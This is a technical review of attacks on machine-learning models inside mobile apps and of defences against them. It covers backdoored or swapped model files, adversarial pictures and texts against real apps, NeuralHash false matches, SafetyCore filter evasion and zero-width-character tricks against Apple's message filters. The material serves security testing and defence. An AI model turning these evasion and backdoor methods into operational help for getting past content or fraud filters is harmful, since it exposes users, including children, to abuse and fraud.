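An attacker can also target model updates by breaking into the server from which an app downloads its model. In 2021, Li and colleagues warned that an attacker could replace a model during the download, or that a hostile app could replace one saved in shared storage. Current versions of Android make both attacks harder by blocking unencrypted connections by default and keeping apps out of one another's storage folders. An app is still exposed if it allows unencrypted connections or saves its model in a folder shared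 with other apps.

An attacker who gains full control of the device, through rooting or malware, can change the model file, the code or the memory while the app runs.

### Does having the model make an attack feasible?

Huang and colleagues argue that access to an on-device model does not by itself make an attack feasible, because the attacker may still be unable to control the victim's input or change the model unnoticed. The published success rates support this argument, because most measure an earlier step in the attack. DeepPayload "successfully attacked" 54 of 116 Google Play apps, meaning that the researchers replaced the model and the app still ran without crashing. They didn't try to get altered apps onto strangers' phones. Another 34 apps resisted repackaging, for example by checking their own signature and stopping if it was wrong. MalModel's figure of 24 out of 58 apps (41%) is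 the same sort of measure, and the 2026 journal version by Hua, Wang and colleagues repeats the percentage.

The argument is weaker when the attacker owns the phone and the victim is a company. Li and colleagues altered a face-login app so that its model produced a chosen person's face data whenever the trigger was in view, which let anyone holding the trigger pass as that person. A fraudster who does this controls the model, the camera and the phone, and needs only a photograph of the target. The fraud succeeds if the company's server accepts the phone's result.

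Some triggers also work without the attacker controlling the victim's input. MalModel can respond to motion blur, which occurs naturally in people's photographs. And if the developer unknowingly ships a poisoned model, the app store delivers it. The claim therefore holds best when the attacker has only a copy of the model and the targets install apps from the official store. It is much less reassuring for a bank that relies on a face check running on the customer's phone, or for a developer who uses models from strangers.

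### Signatures, sealed storage and checks at loading

App signing protects a model that ships inside the app. The developer signs the whole package, and Android checks the signature when it installs the app. Changing even one parameter invalidates the signature, so an attacker has to sign the altered package with a different key. Android won't install that package as an update to the genuine app, but can install it as a new app if the user allows outside sources. Apple must approve the signing identity, so an attacker needs a usable Apple certificate or a jailbroken iPhone. On both systems, signing doesn't detect a model that was poisoned before the developer signed the app.

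Verified boot protects models that are part of the operating system. Each stage of start-up checks the next, beginning with a key the manufacturer built into the hardware. The phone then checks system files against a tree of hashes, made by hashing each block of storage, then hashing groups of those hashes until a single value remains, which the manufacturer has signed. Apple's signed system volume works on the same principle.

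Suppose a sealed 1.5-gigabyte model fills about 366,000 blocks of 4 kilobytes each. If each block of hashes holds 128 entries, the phone can verify any one block of the model with four hash calculations. Altering a parameter would change the hash of its block and every hash above it. The seal covers only the system image, not apps the user installed or models downloaded separately later. Unlocking an Android phone's bootloader, the software that starts the operating system, also weakens the protection.

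A model fetched after installation therefore needs its own check, even if it arrives over an encrypted connection, which protects the file only in transit. The app can carry the expected hash, which works if the model never changes between app versions. A signature is more flexible because the developer can sign each new model with a private key, and the app can check the signature using a public key in its package. The signed data should include the model's name and version number, so that an attacker can't substitute an old model with a known flaw. The private key should stay off the download server, because an intruder there could use it to sign a replacement.

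The app should save the model in private storage and check the same bytes that it loads. If it checks the file and then opens it again, another process may be able to swap the file in between. Someone who repackages the app can still delete the check, as with MMGuard, because it runs in the app's own code.

### What app and device attestation add

Attestation helps a server decide whether to trust an app. An Android app can request a verdict from Google's Play Integrity service, which the developer's server then checks. The verdict shows whether Google Play recognises the app and whether the device passes integrity checks. At the strictest level, these checks rely on evidence from the phone's hardware. Apple's App Attest creates a key in the phone's protected hardware and certifies that it belongs to a genuine copy of the app. The app signs later requests with that key.

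A repackaged app should fail both checks if the server makes the decision. If the app reads the verdict itself, an attacker can remove the code that reads it. App Attest can't reliably identify a jailbroken phone, so a genuine app may pass while other software interferes with it.

Neither service inspects a model that the app downloaded. The developer can partly address this by having the app hash the loaded model and include the hash in the data that the attestation protects, so that the server can compare it with the hashes of released models. Malware that controls the operating system may still change the model in memory after the app hashes it. Attestation does little for an app that works entirely offline, such as the traffic-sign reader, because there is no server to reject an altered copy.

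| Check | Model inside the app | Model fetched after installation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| App signing | Reveals a change when the phone installs the app | No protection | Poison present before signing; a copy under another key |
| Verified boot and sealed storage | No direct protection | No protection | Anything outside the system image |
| Hash or signature check at loading | Reveals a changed file | Reveals a changed file | Altered preparation code; a repackaged app without the check |
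| App and device attestation | Reveals most repackaged apps to a server | Only if the app reports the model's hash | Offline use; some compromised phones |
| Known pictures through the whole app | Reveals broad changes in behaviour | The same | A backdoor whose trigger isn't in the test set |

### Checks for a release

A team should check a model for poisoning before signing it, because a signature only helps detect changes made after signing. The team should run the tampering tests on its own app and phones.

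1. Record the supplier, version and hash of every model, including models that arrive inside other companies' software. The check fails if the release contains a model that nobody can trace, or one whose hash differs from the supplier's.
2. Inspect the structure of the file that ships. A second path from input to output that doesn't appear in the original design suggests an added branch.
3. If an outside model arrives in full precision, add noise before converting it and measure its accuracy again. An unacceptable drop in accuracy means the noise is too strong. If the shipped file is identical to a conversion without noise, somebody has skipped the step.
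4. Run a fixed set of pictures through the finished app on several phones, and compare each answer and the loading time with a trusted build. Look for unexplained changes in the answers, especially several that move to the same label, or a model that suddenly takes longer to load.
5. Change the model in a test copy of the app, sign the copy with another key and try to install it, both over the genuine app and on a clean phone. Installation over the genuine app should be impossible. On a clean Android phone the copy may install, but the check fails if it can then use the company's service.
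6. Replace a downloaded model with an altered file, then with an older file that has a valid signature. Repeat both tests with the phone offline. The app fails if it loads either one.
7. Send requests to the server from the altered app, from a rooted phone and from a genuine app that reports an unknown model hash. If the server approves a payment or a face login in any of these cases, attestation isn't protecting that decision.

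## Testing image and text classifiers against altered inputs

Signing and attestation can show that an app and its model are genuine, but a genuine model can still misread an input that an attacker has deliberately altered. The attacker doesn't need to touch the victim's phone. Testing for this risk means checking how easily an attacker can find a misleading input and whether they can get it to the model.

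### Finding a misleading input

An attacker who has the model can follow its gradient in small steps, as the first section explained.

A made-up model with two inputs shows why one large step may not be enough. Let d1 and d2 be the changes to the inputs, each between −1 and 1, and let the score be:

z = 0.5 + 0.4 × d1 + 0.1 × d2 + 0.6 × d1 × d2

The attacker wants the score z to fall below 0. At the start, z rises with both inputs, so a single full step lowers both to −1. The last term then adds 0.6, which leaves the score at 0.6, higher than before. With steps of 0.25, the attacker finds after the first step that raising d2 now lowers the score, and starts raising it. After six steps, d1 = −1, d2 = 1 and the score is −0.4. A tester who tried only the single step would wrongly pass this model.

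Gradient attacks are hard to run on phone models because these models normally don't compute gradients. *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (2022) stated that nobody could yet turn a TensorFlow Lite model back into its trainable form. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) presents REOM, a tool that gets around this by rebuilding the model in PyTorch, a common research framework. The paper reports that REOM converted 92.6% of 244 real models. Gradient attacks on the converted models succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for ordinary black-box attacks. Low success rates in older studies may therefore be due more to weak attack tools than to robust models.

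An attacker can also work from a similar public model. Many developers take a public image model and retrain part of it for their own task. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, looked for the public original by comparing structures:

similarity = (L − D) / L

L is the number of layers in the two models together, and D is the number of layers to add, remove or replace to turn one into the other. Models with 30 and 32 layers that differ by six such edits are 90% similar, and the researchers accepted 80% as a match. They then compared the parameters to see which layers the developer had left unchanged, and retrained the public model in the same way to separate just two classes, such as melanoma and the harmless moles that the app most often confuses with it. This stand-in has gradients, and pictures that fool it often fool the app's model too, which researchers call transfer. In a trial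 on flower photographs, pictures altered against the unmodified public model fooled the retrained one 16% of the time. Pictures altered against two versions of the stand-in fooled it 34% and 40% of the time.

An attacker who can see only the app's answers can use them to train a substitute model, as Ren and colleagues did with the smile detector. Deng and colleagues automated the search for training pictures by reading the app's labels and collecting matching images from public sources. They sent 50,000 queries to the traffic-light model in Nexar, a dash-cam app, and trained a substitute on the answers. Of ten pictures altered against the substitute, eight fooled the app's model. The app runs on the attacker's own phone, so no server counts the queries. Black-box attacks took 69 minutes per model on average, compared with under 10 for white-box attacks, so time is a modest obstacle.

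A letter can't be changed by a small amount such as 2/255, as a pixel value can, so an attacker swaps words, misspells them or substitutes characters that look alike, while trying to keep the meaning clear to a reader. Suppose a spam filter adds 1.2 for "free", 1.5 for "prize" and 0.8 for "claim", then subtracts 2.2. A message with all three words scores 1.3, and the sigmoid gives 0.79, above the filter's threshold of 0.5. If the sender misspells "prize" in a way that a reader understands but the filter doesn't recognise, the score falls to −0.2 and the sigmoid gives 0.45, so the filter lets the message through.

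### What worked on real apps

Deng and colleagues collected 62,583 Android apps and extracted 245 distinct models. They allowed each colour value in an image to change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, eight times the change in the first section's example. They counted a model as defeated if an attack fooled it on at least 80% of the test pictures. Existing attack tools defeated 16 models (6.5%) directly. After the researchers worked out how each app prepares its pictures and what its outputs mean, the total rose to 116 (47%).

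The 6.5% is a poor measure of how well the models resist attack, because only 21 of the 245 models could take test pictures without any adaptation. Attacks defeated 16 of those. Another 156 models needed the app's own preparation, such as colour scaling, and attacks defeated 80 of them once it was applied. The 47% may be too low for image classifiers, because the researchers attacked only image models but seem to have kept sound and text models in the total. The best single attack method defeated 86 models, so a team using only that method would have missed 30 vulnerable ones.

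Huang and Chen started from 63,112 Google Play apps, of which 394 contained TensorFlow Lite models. They excluded 280 that used only Google's standard vision models. Of the remaining 114 apps, 53 had adapted a recognisable public model, and the attack succeeded on 38 of those 53 (72%). Some attacks failed because the app had no label file naming its classes, or because the researchers found too few pictures of a rare condition to train the stand-in model.

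Error rates on altered images varied widely among the three apps examined more closely. A skin-cancer app misclassified 47 of 50 altered melanoma pictures, and a traffic-sign app misread 38 of 50 stop signs. An app that reads out the value of banknotes for blind users got 28 of 50 wrong.

iPhone apps gave less protection than their developers might expect. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, found 1,883 models in 334 apps and matched 332 of them to models in the Android versions. They treated Apple's Core ML models as hiding their parameters, so they rebuilt ten of them from the Android copies, altered pictures against those and tried the pictures on the iPhone models. The average success rate was 72% on Android and 70% on the iPhone in the detailed results, although the paper's introduction gives 75% for the iPhone. The bird-identification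 app Merlin even had different model versions on the two systems, and the attack still worked 76% of the time on the iPhone.

Those rates include only changes that three doctoral students judged hard to notice, and each model was tested on about ten pictures per method. None of the three app studies tested attacks on a text model.

### When a false match does the harm

In 2021 Apple proposed checking photographs on users' phones against known images of child sexual abuse, a plan it later dropped. The check relied on NeuralHash, a model that turns a picture into a short code called a perceptual hash. A perceptual hash is meant to stay the same, or nearly so, when somebody resizes or lightly edits the picture, whereas the file hashes in the previous section change completely if one bit changes.

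A scanner for known abuse images can miss one, or it can wrongly match an innocent picture, and the person harmed by a false match may only have received the picture from someone else. According to *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), anonymous people produced several false matches within 48 hours of the publication of NeuralHash's code. They made pictures whose hashes matched those of images chosen beforehand, which is harder than finding any two pictures that share a hash. Having the scanner on the device helps an attacker, who can query it repeatedly and may be able to extract the model.

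*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) produced false matches in the same model with only minor visible changes to pictures, and also altered pictures so that their codes changed. Looser matching would catch more of these altered copies, but it would also flag more innocent pictures. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) examined perceptual hashing more generally, and its attack changed more than 99.9% of images enough to escape detection while preserving their content. Thresholds loose enough to make the attack harder would probably flag more than a billion images wrongly every day. Adding altered copies to the list of known images wouldn't solve the problem, because the attack can produce many different alterations of the same picture.

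### Who controls what the phone sees

As the previous section mentioned, Huang and colleagues object in their review that an attacker may be unable to control the victim's input. They put this more strongly for adversarial examples, where the attacker must alter the input or repackage the app. They call these steps "impracticable and detectable" once the app is on someone's phone. Yujin Huang, the review's first author, also led *Smart App Attack*, in which such attacks worked in the laboratory.

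The objection applies well to the skin-cancer and banknote apps, because users photograph their own skin or the note in their hand, and an attacker would have to alter one of those first. It applies less well to inputs that come from other people.

| Input | Who can alter it | What may undo the change | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of the user's own skin or banknote | Almost nobody else | Camera angle and lighting | Altered image files |
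| A picture in a message | The sender | Compression and resizing by the messaging app | Altered files on an explicit-image filter; NeuralHash |
| A text message | The sender | Very little, since the characters usually arrive unchanged | No text models in the three app studies |
| A street sign | Anyone who can reach the sign | Distance, angle, weather | Mostly altered image files |
| A screenshot that an assistant reads | Whoever wrote the page or message on screen | Screen size, scaling and surrounding content | Nothing in the three app studies |

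Pictures in messages are the clearest exception. Deng and colleagues found the same explicit-image filter in 19 social and video apps, and altered a photograph of a dog so that the filter classed it as explicit. They had to allow a change of about 36 of the 255 colour steps, which a person might well notice. They did not send the picture through a messaging service, so it is unknown whether it would still fool the filter after delivery. Android's SafetyCore and Apple's message filter, which a later section assesses, also check pictures that other people send.

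The user's control is no protection if the user is the attacker. Someone who wants to send an explicit picture could disable the filter in their own app, but Deng and colleagues point out that the server or the recipient's phone may still block the picture. Apps also have integrity checks, so altering the picture can be easier than modifying the app. A fraudster trying to pass a face check likewise chooses what the camera sees.

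Deng and colleagues suggest that an attacker could fix an altered street sign to the back of a car to mislead a driver behind it who uses a dash-cam app. This case is harder to judge because their eight successes out of ten used pictures fed to the model, not objects on a road. *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a testing tool that found robustness flaws in 56 of 100 models from apps, and physical attacks against three. Hu and colleagues did not study remote delivery, but note that an attacker could place an altered object where users will photograph it.

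A web page's author controls much of what appears in a screenshot, but not when the user takes it or at what size. An attacker may find it simpler to write instructions in plain words on the page. This is called prompt injection, and it needs different defences.

The objection is therefore weak for features that automatically process other people's content. A team can tell which case applies by listing every source of the model's input and who chooses that input.

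### Running the test

A test can start with the changes an attacker is able to make. For a picture in a message, it might use limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 colour steps, with a separate test in which the attacker may replace a small patch entirely. Deng and colleagues used a patch of 20 by 20 pixels to hide a face from a detector in five images. Limits on colour steps are of little use for a sticker on a sign, which can be bright and obvious and still look like ordinary graffiti. For text, a test can limit the number of edits and ask readers who haven't seen the original what the altered message means.

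An evaluation should test misses and false alarms as separate attacks, both starting from pictures that the model classifies correctly. For a filter that flags explicit pictures, one attack alters explicit pictures until the filter passes them, and the other alters ordinary pictures until the filter flags them. If the test set contains 20 explicit pictures and 980 ordinary ones, and the attacked filter misses 12 of the explicit pictures and wrongly flags 10 of the ordinary ones, its overall accuracy is still 97.8%, although it misses 60% of the explicit pictures.

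Testers should put altered pictures through the same steps as real ones by sending them through the messaging service, cropping them, taking screenshots and letting the app resize them. Many alterations will stop working, but a careful attacker can plan for these changes by averaging the gradient over many random crops and compression levels and using that average to alter the picture. Testers should try attacks with and without this planning, because results from an attacker who ignores compression make the classifier look safer than it is. For signs, they should print the altered versions and photograph them from several distances and angles and in different light.

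Report an interval with every rate. If an attack succeeds in a share p of n attempts, the Wilson interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. Huang and Chen's 47 out of 50 gives a range of 84% to 98%, and their 28 out of 50 gives 42% to 69%. The 12 misses out of 20 in the example above could reflect a true miss rate anywhere from 39% to 78%, so that test needs a larger number of explicit pictures. Even zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of 7%. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, so fifty video frames of the same sign are closer to one attempt.

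Testing should include attacks on the compressed model that ships as well as the full-precision one. Deng and colleagues found that quantization lowered attack success rates by 5% to 10% at one setting. They attributed this to masked gradients: rounding makes it harder to calculate how to alter an input, but the misleading inputs still exist. The attack that relied least on gradients lost only 1% to 2%.

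### What the defences cost and what gets past them

Adversarial training adds altered pictures, with their correct labels, to the training set. Deng and colleagues tried it on 20 models from real apps, and on average 37.5% of the altered pictures that had fooled a model no longer did. Training took an average of 2.8 hours per model, which is little time for a company, but it can reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. Adversarial training mainly protects against the kind and size of change used in training, so an attacker may get past it with a larger change or a sticker.

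Input cleaning alters the picture slightly before the model receives it, for example by compressing it, to try to remove the attacker's changes. In the same experiment, it stopped 17% of the altered pictures and added about 0.03 seconds per picture. An attacker who knows about the cleaning can account for it when calculating the changes, as they would for a messaging service's compression. Cleaning works better for text, since a filter can convert look-alike characters to ordinary letters before classifying the message, but this won't catch a sender who chooses different words.

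Detectors try to recognise altered pictures and reject them. Deng and colleagues tested two. Given one altered picture and one ordinary one, the better detector would rate the altered one as more suspicious about 82% of the time, and the other about 72%. Many ordinary pictures would also trigger a warning. Each check took about half a second, which is too slow for live video.

There is little newer evidence on these defences, which fits the research gap that Tsiatsikas and colleagues found. Deng and colleagues saw no sign that any app in their collection used them. The four kinds of defence that Huang and colleagues list in 2026 protect the model's secrecy or ownership but don't make the classifier itself harder to fool. The 2022 figures predate tools such as REOM, so a developer should expect a current attacker to do better than those figures suggest.

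Adding a second model takes fairly little storage, since the models that Deng and colleagues collected averaged only 4.35 megabytes. Huang and Chen suggest training several models from different public originals and taking a majority vote, but they did not test the idea. If an altered picture has a 40% chance of fooling each of three models independently, it has a 35% chance of fooling at least two of them, so a majority vote is only slightly better than one model. With two models, the chance of fooling both is 16%, so a filter that blocks a picture when either model flags it would miss 16% of such pictures. But an attacker trying to cause a false alarm would need to fool only one model, and would succeed 64% of the time. Blocking a picture only when both models flag it reverses the two figures. In practice the models also share mistakes, which is why transfer attacks work, so the real benefit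 would be smaller.

A second check works better if it uses different evidence. A driving app can compare a sign with map data, though the map may be out of date. A message filter can consider whether the recipient knows the sender, but this fails if someone has taken over a friend's account. If there is no other evidence, the app can limit how it uses the model's answer. The skin-cancer app told the user "You have healthy skin" after misreading an altered melanoma picture. Advising the user to see a doctor about any changing mole, whatever the model's answer, would take almost no effort and would also help when the model makes an ordinary mistake.

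## Two worked assessments: Android's SafetyCore and Apple's built-in models

Two research teams have each obtained the files for models that come with the phone, worked out what the models do, converted them into a form they could attack, tested them and published the results. One team assessed a single picture filter on Android, and the other assessed more than a thousand model files from Apple's systems.

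### Finding and reading the SafetyCore model

SafetyCore, which Google introduced in November 2024, is an Android system service that classifies content at the request of other apps. Google Messages uses it to blur pictures that may show nudity and display a warning. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) tested version 1.0.757930370 on a Pixel 6 running Android 15.

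They searched the files the service had downloaded and found one containing the short label that identifies the TensorFlow Lite format. The label is inside the file, so renaming the file would not have hidden it. Encrypting the file would have hidden the label, but only until the runtime loaded the model.

The model's input has the shape 1 × 224 × 224 × 3, which suggests one 224-by-224-pixel picture with three colour values per pixel. Its output is four numbers, each computed separately by a sigmoid, so one picture can score high on several at once. A model that had to choose one of four classes would normally produce scores that add up to 1.

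The team then ran explicit and ordinary pictures through the model. Explicit pictures pushed some of the four scores above 0.5, while ordinary ones left them all below it. The researchers didn't need to know what the four scores stood for. They concluded that the developers had probably trained the model with a standard measure of error, binary cross-entropy, which for one output is:

loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

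Here p is the model's score and y is the right answer, 1 or 0. For an explicit picture y is 1, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.92. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker changes the picture to raise it.

### Why quantization did not protect it

SafetyCore's model stores its parameters as 8-bit integers, and the usual attack tools can't compute gradients on those directly. But the runtime has to know what each integer stands for, so the file also holds two numbers for the conversion, a scale and a zero point:

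parameter ≈ scale × (stored integer − zero point)

Suppose the scale is 0.02, the zero point is 10 and the original parameter was 0.537. Dividing by the scale and adding the zero point gives 36.85, which rounds to 37. Anyone with the file can reverse this and get 0.02 × (37 − 10) = 0.54. The error is at most half the scale, or 0.01 here, unless the original value was outside the range that 8 bits can represent.

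Guyomard and colleagues used REOM, the conversion tool from the previous section, to do this for the whole model and rebuild it in PyTorch. They saw no significant difference between the rebuilt model's answers and the original's. An attacker who rebuilds the model this way avoids most of the gradient masking that Deng and colleagues encountered.

### A false alarm shown and a miss claimed

The team altered pictures in small steps, following the gradient of the loss and trimming any colour value that had moved too far. Their example script takes 100 steps by default and allows colour values to change by up to 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 2.5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

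To cause false alarms, the researchers altered three harmless pictures until the extracted model classed them as explicit, then sent them to an Android phone. Google Messages blurred all three. Deng and colleagues, by contrast, never sent their altered dog photograph through a messaging service.

The test conditions were favourable to the attack, though. Each picture was already 224 by 224 pixels, so the phone didn't have to shrink it, and the file format kept every colour value exactly. The researchers warn that JPEG compression would remove part of the change. An attacker using an ordinary 12-megapixel photograph would have to plan for both shrinking and compression.

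To cause a miss, an attacker starts with an explicit picture and alters it to lower its scores. Guyomard and colleagues write that the method is the same as for a false alarm and that they left out examples for ethical reasons. A miss may be harder to produce, however. If the service blurs a picture whenever any of the four scores exceeds 0.5, a false alarm needs only one score above 0.5, while a miss needs all four to stay at or below it. An attacker with the model's parameters can probably cause misses, but three false alarms are weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed.

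The researchers conclude that an attacker can bypass the filter completely, whatever the picture, because all Android devices share the same model. Sharing a model does reduce the attacker's work, since an attack developed on one phone could work on many. But the researchers tested one phone and one version of the service, and give no success rate. They chose their three pictures as illustrations, and even if these were a random sample, three successes out of three would be compatible with a true rate as low as 44%. They also accept that altered pictures may stop working when the model changes.

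The team also tried a model inversion attack, which aims to reconstruct typical training pictures from the parameters, but the process quickly collapsed. They think each category covers too wide a range of pictures for this to work. This is mildly reassuring, since the training pictures for a nudity filter are presumably sensitive, but it was a single attempt with one method.

The paper does not mention a report to Google before publication.

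### What Google has changed since

Anyone relying on these results would have to repeat the test, because SafetyCore has since changed. APKMirror, a site that archives Android apps, lists a much later version, 1.0.1007369049, from November 2026 (*What's new in Android System SafetyCore 1.0.835248313*). Google has also extended the warnings from pictures to videos, as Android Authority (2025) reported in October 2025. The 2025 paper contains no test on video.

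Google now says on its help page that the feature may miss nudity or flag content that contains none. When the feature flags a picture, it blurs it and warns the user, who can still choose to open it. The warnings are off by default for adults and on by default for teenagers. Children with supervised accounts can't turn them off, but their parents can. A missed image therefore matters most for children and teenagers, since many adults never had the warnings on.

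Google's other main change lets anyone check whether a copy of one of its Android apps is official. It now publishes a log of hashes for production versions released after 1 May 2026. The log covers app packages, but Guyomard's team found the model among downloaded files, so a matching entry would not verify the model if it is still delivered that way. The log would not help against altered pictures either, because they fool the genuine model. None of Google's pages on the feature mentions training the model to resist such pictures.

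More apps may soon depend on these verdicts. The documentation for Google's *ContentSafetyManager*, an Android interface still in development, describes how an app can submit content and have it classified as allowed, warning, blocked or unclassified. IlSoftware.it's *Android introduce la scansione locale delle immagini* links the interface to SafetyCore and notes that it doesn't give apps access to files they couldn't already open.

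Android Authority's *More Android apps could soon save you from sending accidental nudes* (2026) describes code in a test version of Android 17 that would add SafetyCore checks to the Photo Picker, the system screen for choosing pictures to share. A user could avoid these checks by sending the picture as a file.

False alarms will do more harm if apps begin to block content. Currently, the recipient of a wrongly blurred picture can tap through the warning, but a blocked picture might never arrive. A developer who plans to use the "blocked" answer should measure false alarms on altered pictures before deciding how the app responds to that answer.

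### A census of Apple's models

In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) studied the Core ML models that Apple builds into its own systems. They took files from Apple's published software for the iPhone, iPad, Apple TV and Mac, from an old iPhone X, and from a jailbroken virtual iPhone, a program that imitates the phone on a computer.

They collected 1,137 model files. Many are copies, because Apple often ships the same file on several products. For example, all 22 uncompiled models on the iPad were identical to the iPhone's. The virtual iPhone held 320 model files, for tasks such as speech, battery charging, photo analysis and sorting messages.

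To find readable parameters, the researchers sampled each block of stored weights and checked whether the bytes made sense as ordinary decimal numbers. By this test and a few related ones, 368 files (32%) had readable parameters, which is best treated as a rough count. The test may overcount because it accepts samples that consist of a single repeated number. Of the 281 blocks of weights that passed, 43 passed only on such samples, and those 43 hold 52% of the readable data by size. The researchers also warn that the test may undercount, since quantized files may have readable parameters outside the sampled parts.

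Readable parameters are a weakness only if someone gains by reading them. A message filter's parameters help a sender find out what the filter lets through, whereas few people would want to steal a battery-charging model.

Apple ships most of these models in a compiled form that desktop tools can't normally load. Agyemang and colleagues wrote a converter and tried it on 855 compiled models. It produced 155 working copies (18%). Another 11 failed in the compiler or at the first prediction, and the remaining 689 didn't contain the kind of program description the converter needs. For at least some models, testers no longer need to go through Android versions, as Hu and colleagues did.

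The team then ran altered inputs through 221 model copies and compared 77,396 pairs of answers. In the worst cases, every answer changed. These results are weak evidence about real attacks, because many of the alterations were drastic, such as setting every input to zero, multiplying inputs by ten or deleting half of them. Deleting half the inputs changed 67% of the answers of a model that sorts people by income, but a good model might also change its answer after losing half its information. Anyone able to make such changes on a victim's phone would also already control the software that feeds the model.

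Changing a single word-piece altered a code-completion model's top suggestion in 18 of 21 trials, but the suggestion did not change in a cross-check with inputs built another way. The researchers report the discrepancy as unresolved.

### Text messages that change their label

The message filters matter more to an outsider, because anyone with a phone number can send a text. These tests cover the text of messages, not Apple's separate check for explicit pictures.

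Apple's filter uses two models. The main one labels a message as promotional or transactional, and the other sorts transactional messages into orders, reminders, finance and others. Apple ships different versions for Indian English, Brazilian Portuguese and US English. On a test set of 20 messages, the main Indian-English model labelled all 20 correctly and the main Brazilian one only 11.

The researchers inserted zero-width characters, which are invisible on screen, between the letters of each message. The model therefore receives a different string of characters and may no longer recognise the words. The Indian-English model changed its label on 13 of the 20 messages (65%, with a 95% interval of about 43% to 82%). Three copies of the model gave the same result, but they are identical files, so the repetition adds no evidence.

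The 65% includes label changes in both directions, but a spammer gains only when a promotional message gets the transactional label. The Brazilian model got 11 messages right overall while recognising only 10% of the promotional ones, which implies that the test set has ten messages of each kind. Between three and ten of the 13 changes therefore let a promotional message through, and the rest, at least three, turned a genuine notice into a promotion.

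Replacing every Latin letter with a similar-looking Cyrillic one changed 10 of the 20 labels. The same number would change if the model gave every altered message the same label.

The second model did not make up for the main model's mistakes. Zero-width characters changed its answer on 10 of the 20 messages, and on five of those they had also changed the main model's answer. Only two messages kept both of their original labels. Even a reliable second model wouldn't help much, because it sorts messages that have already passed as transactional and doesn't look for spam.

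The US version also came with its decision threshold. The phone labels a message promotional only if it scores at least 0.85, so an alteration that lowers a score from 0.88 to 0.84 is enough to avoid the label. The lists where Apple could have added fixed rules were empty.

Testing the US model itself was harder because the researchers couldn't find the stage that turns text into the numbers the model reads. They substituted one that assigns a random-looking set of 256 numbers to each character. With this stand-in, zero-width characters changed 14 of 20 labels (70%). The researchers call this an approximate upper bound for the real filter, but they haven't shown that it is. The model was trained on different inputs, so the real rate could be higher or lower.

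Phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money, got past the filters without any disguise. The team wrote ten, and the filters labelled eight or nine of them as transactional, depending on the version. The 95% interval for eight out of ten is 49% to 94%. This result is not very surprising, because a phishing text often imitates a delivery notice or a bank alert, and the filter's job is to separate such notices from advertising. Whatever the exact percentage, a buyer would be wrong to assume that "message filtering" covers fraud.

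All these figures are based on the models' labels. Agyemang and colleagues did not send the messages to a phone to see where the Messages app would put them, and they don't know what other checks the app applies.

They suggest removing zero-width characters and converting unusual forms of letters to standard ones before classification, though they did not test this. It would be safer to clean only the copy that the model reads, because some Indian scripts need invisible joining characters to display correctly. Replacing look-alike letters from other alphabets requires a separate table of easily confused characters. Speed should not be an obstacle, as the Indian-English model took 13 to 52 milliseconds per message on the virtual phone. The slowest message was full of zero-width characters and took 1.7 times as long as the same message without them.

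### A 16-byte edit and a reboot

The researchers also altered models in place on the virtual iPhone. One of these models helps decide whether to group suggestions or show the most recent first. They overwrote 16 bytes of its weights, four numbers' worth, with extreme values. The model switched from grouping to recency on seven of the eight test inputs and was evenly split between them on the eighth.

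The edit replaced 16 of the 208 bytes in this model's weight file, or about 8%. In a second model, which predicts whether a person will use a widget, reversing the signs in 64 bytes changed every test answer from "Not Engaged" to "Engaged".

Both edits needed a jailbroken device, because the models are in the sealed system storage described earlier. With that access, one command made the storage writable. Restarting the virtual phone restored the seal and the original answers. An attacker who took control of a running, unmodified iPhone could read the models but not rewrite them.

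Agyemang and colleagues argue that someone who also controlled the start-up process could make an edit permanent, but they didn't demonstrate this. They called the altered models directly and did not observe any part of iOS acting on a wrong output.

They found no check of the weights when the system loads a model, and they recommend comparing each file with a known hash at that point. This would catch both edits. But Apple marks these two models as updatable, meaning the phone may retrain them for its owner. A fixed hash would reject a legitimate update, so the phone would have to sign each retrained version with its own key. In any case, an attacker with this much control could usually do worse things than reorder suggestions.

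### The crash and Apple's answer

Loading one of Apple's own hand-gesture models crashed the app that loaded it. It did so in all four attempts on an ordinary iPad Pro, and again on the virtual iPhone and on macOS 27. The researchers traced the crash to code that keeps reading rows of weights past the end of the file. They found no way to use the fault for anything beyond a crash.

The crash would be more serious if a stranger could trigger it by sending a video. The team tried a video containing hands, but Apple's media-analysis service did not crash. It also did not crash in a run of almost 14 hours on an updated device.

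The researchers filed three reports with Apple. One described the crash, and the other two described internal information left in model files: build codes in 166 models and the location of an internal storage folder. The storage addresses they tested returned only a "not found" error. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports because the issues did not cross a security boundary, a test that a later section examines. Apple said of the crash that "it only crashes your own application process", and the researchers agree.

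They chose not to report the missing check on weights, because exploiting it requires control of the device. They also left out the phishing result, because they regard it as a question of how well the filter works. The three reports did not include the zero-width result either. Apple's refusal therefore did not cover the message filters or the edited weights, which are the findings most relevant to someone assessing a similar feature.

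### What the two assessments prove for each attacker

| Attacker | SafetyCore | Apple's models |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who sends content | Can make Google Messages blur a harmless picture, shown three times on an older version; a miss is plausible but has no published rate | Can change the label of a text on a small test set; where the text lands is unknown |
| Someone nearby | Nothing tested | Nothing tested; the team recovered wake-word models but played no sound to a device |
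| Another app | Nothing tested | Can probably load and crash on the hand-gesture model, but the team did not test this from inside an ordinary app's restrictions |
| The owner, or a person holding the phone | Can copy the model and rebuild it for attacks | Can read many models; can alter one on a jailbroken device until it restarts |
| The service provider | Google states that pictures and results stay on the phone; the researchers did not test this | Outside the study, which assumes that Apple's own updates are genuine |

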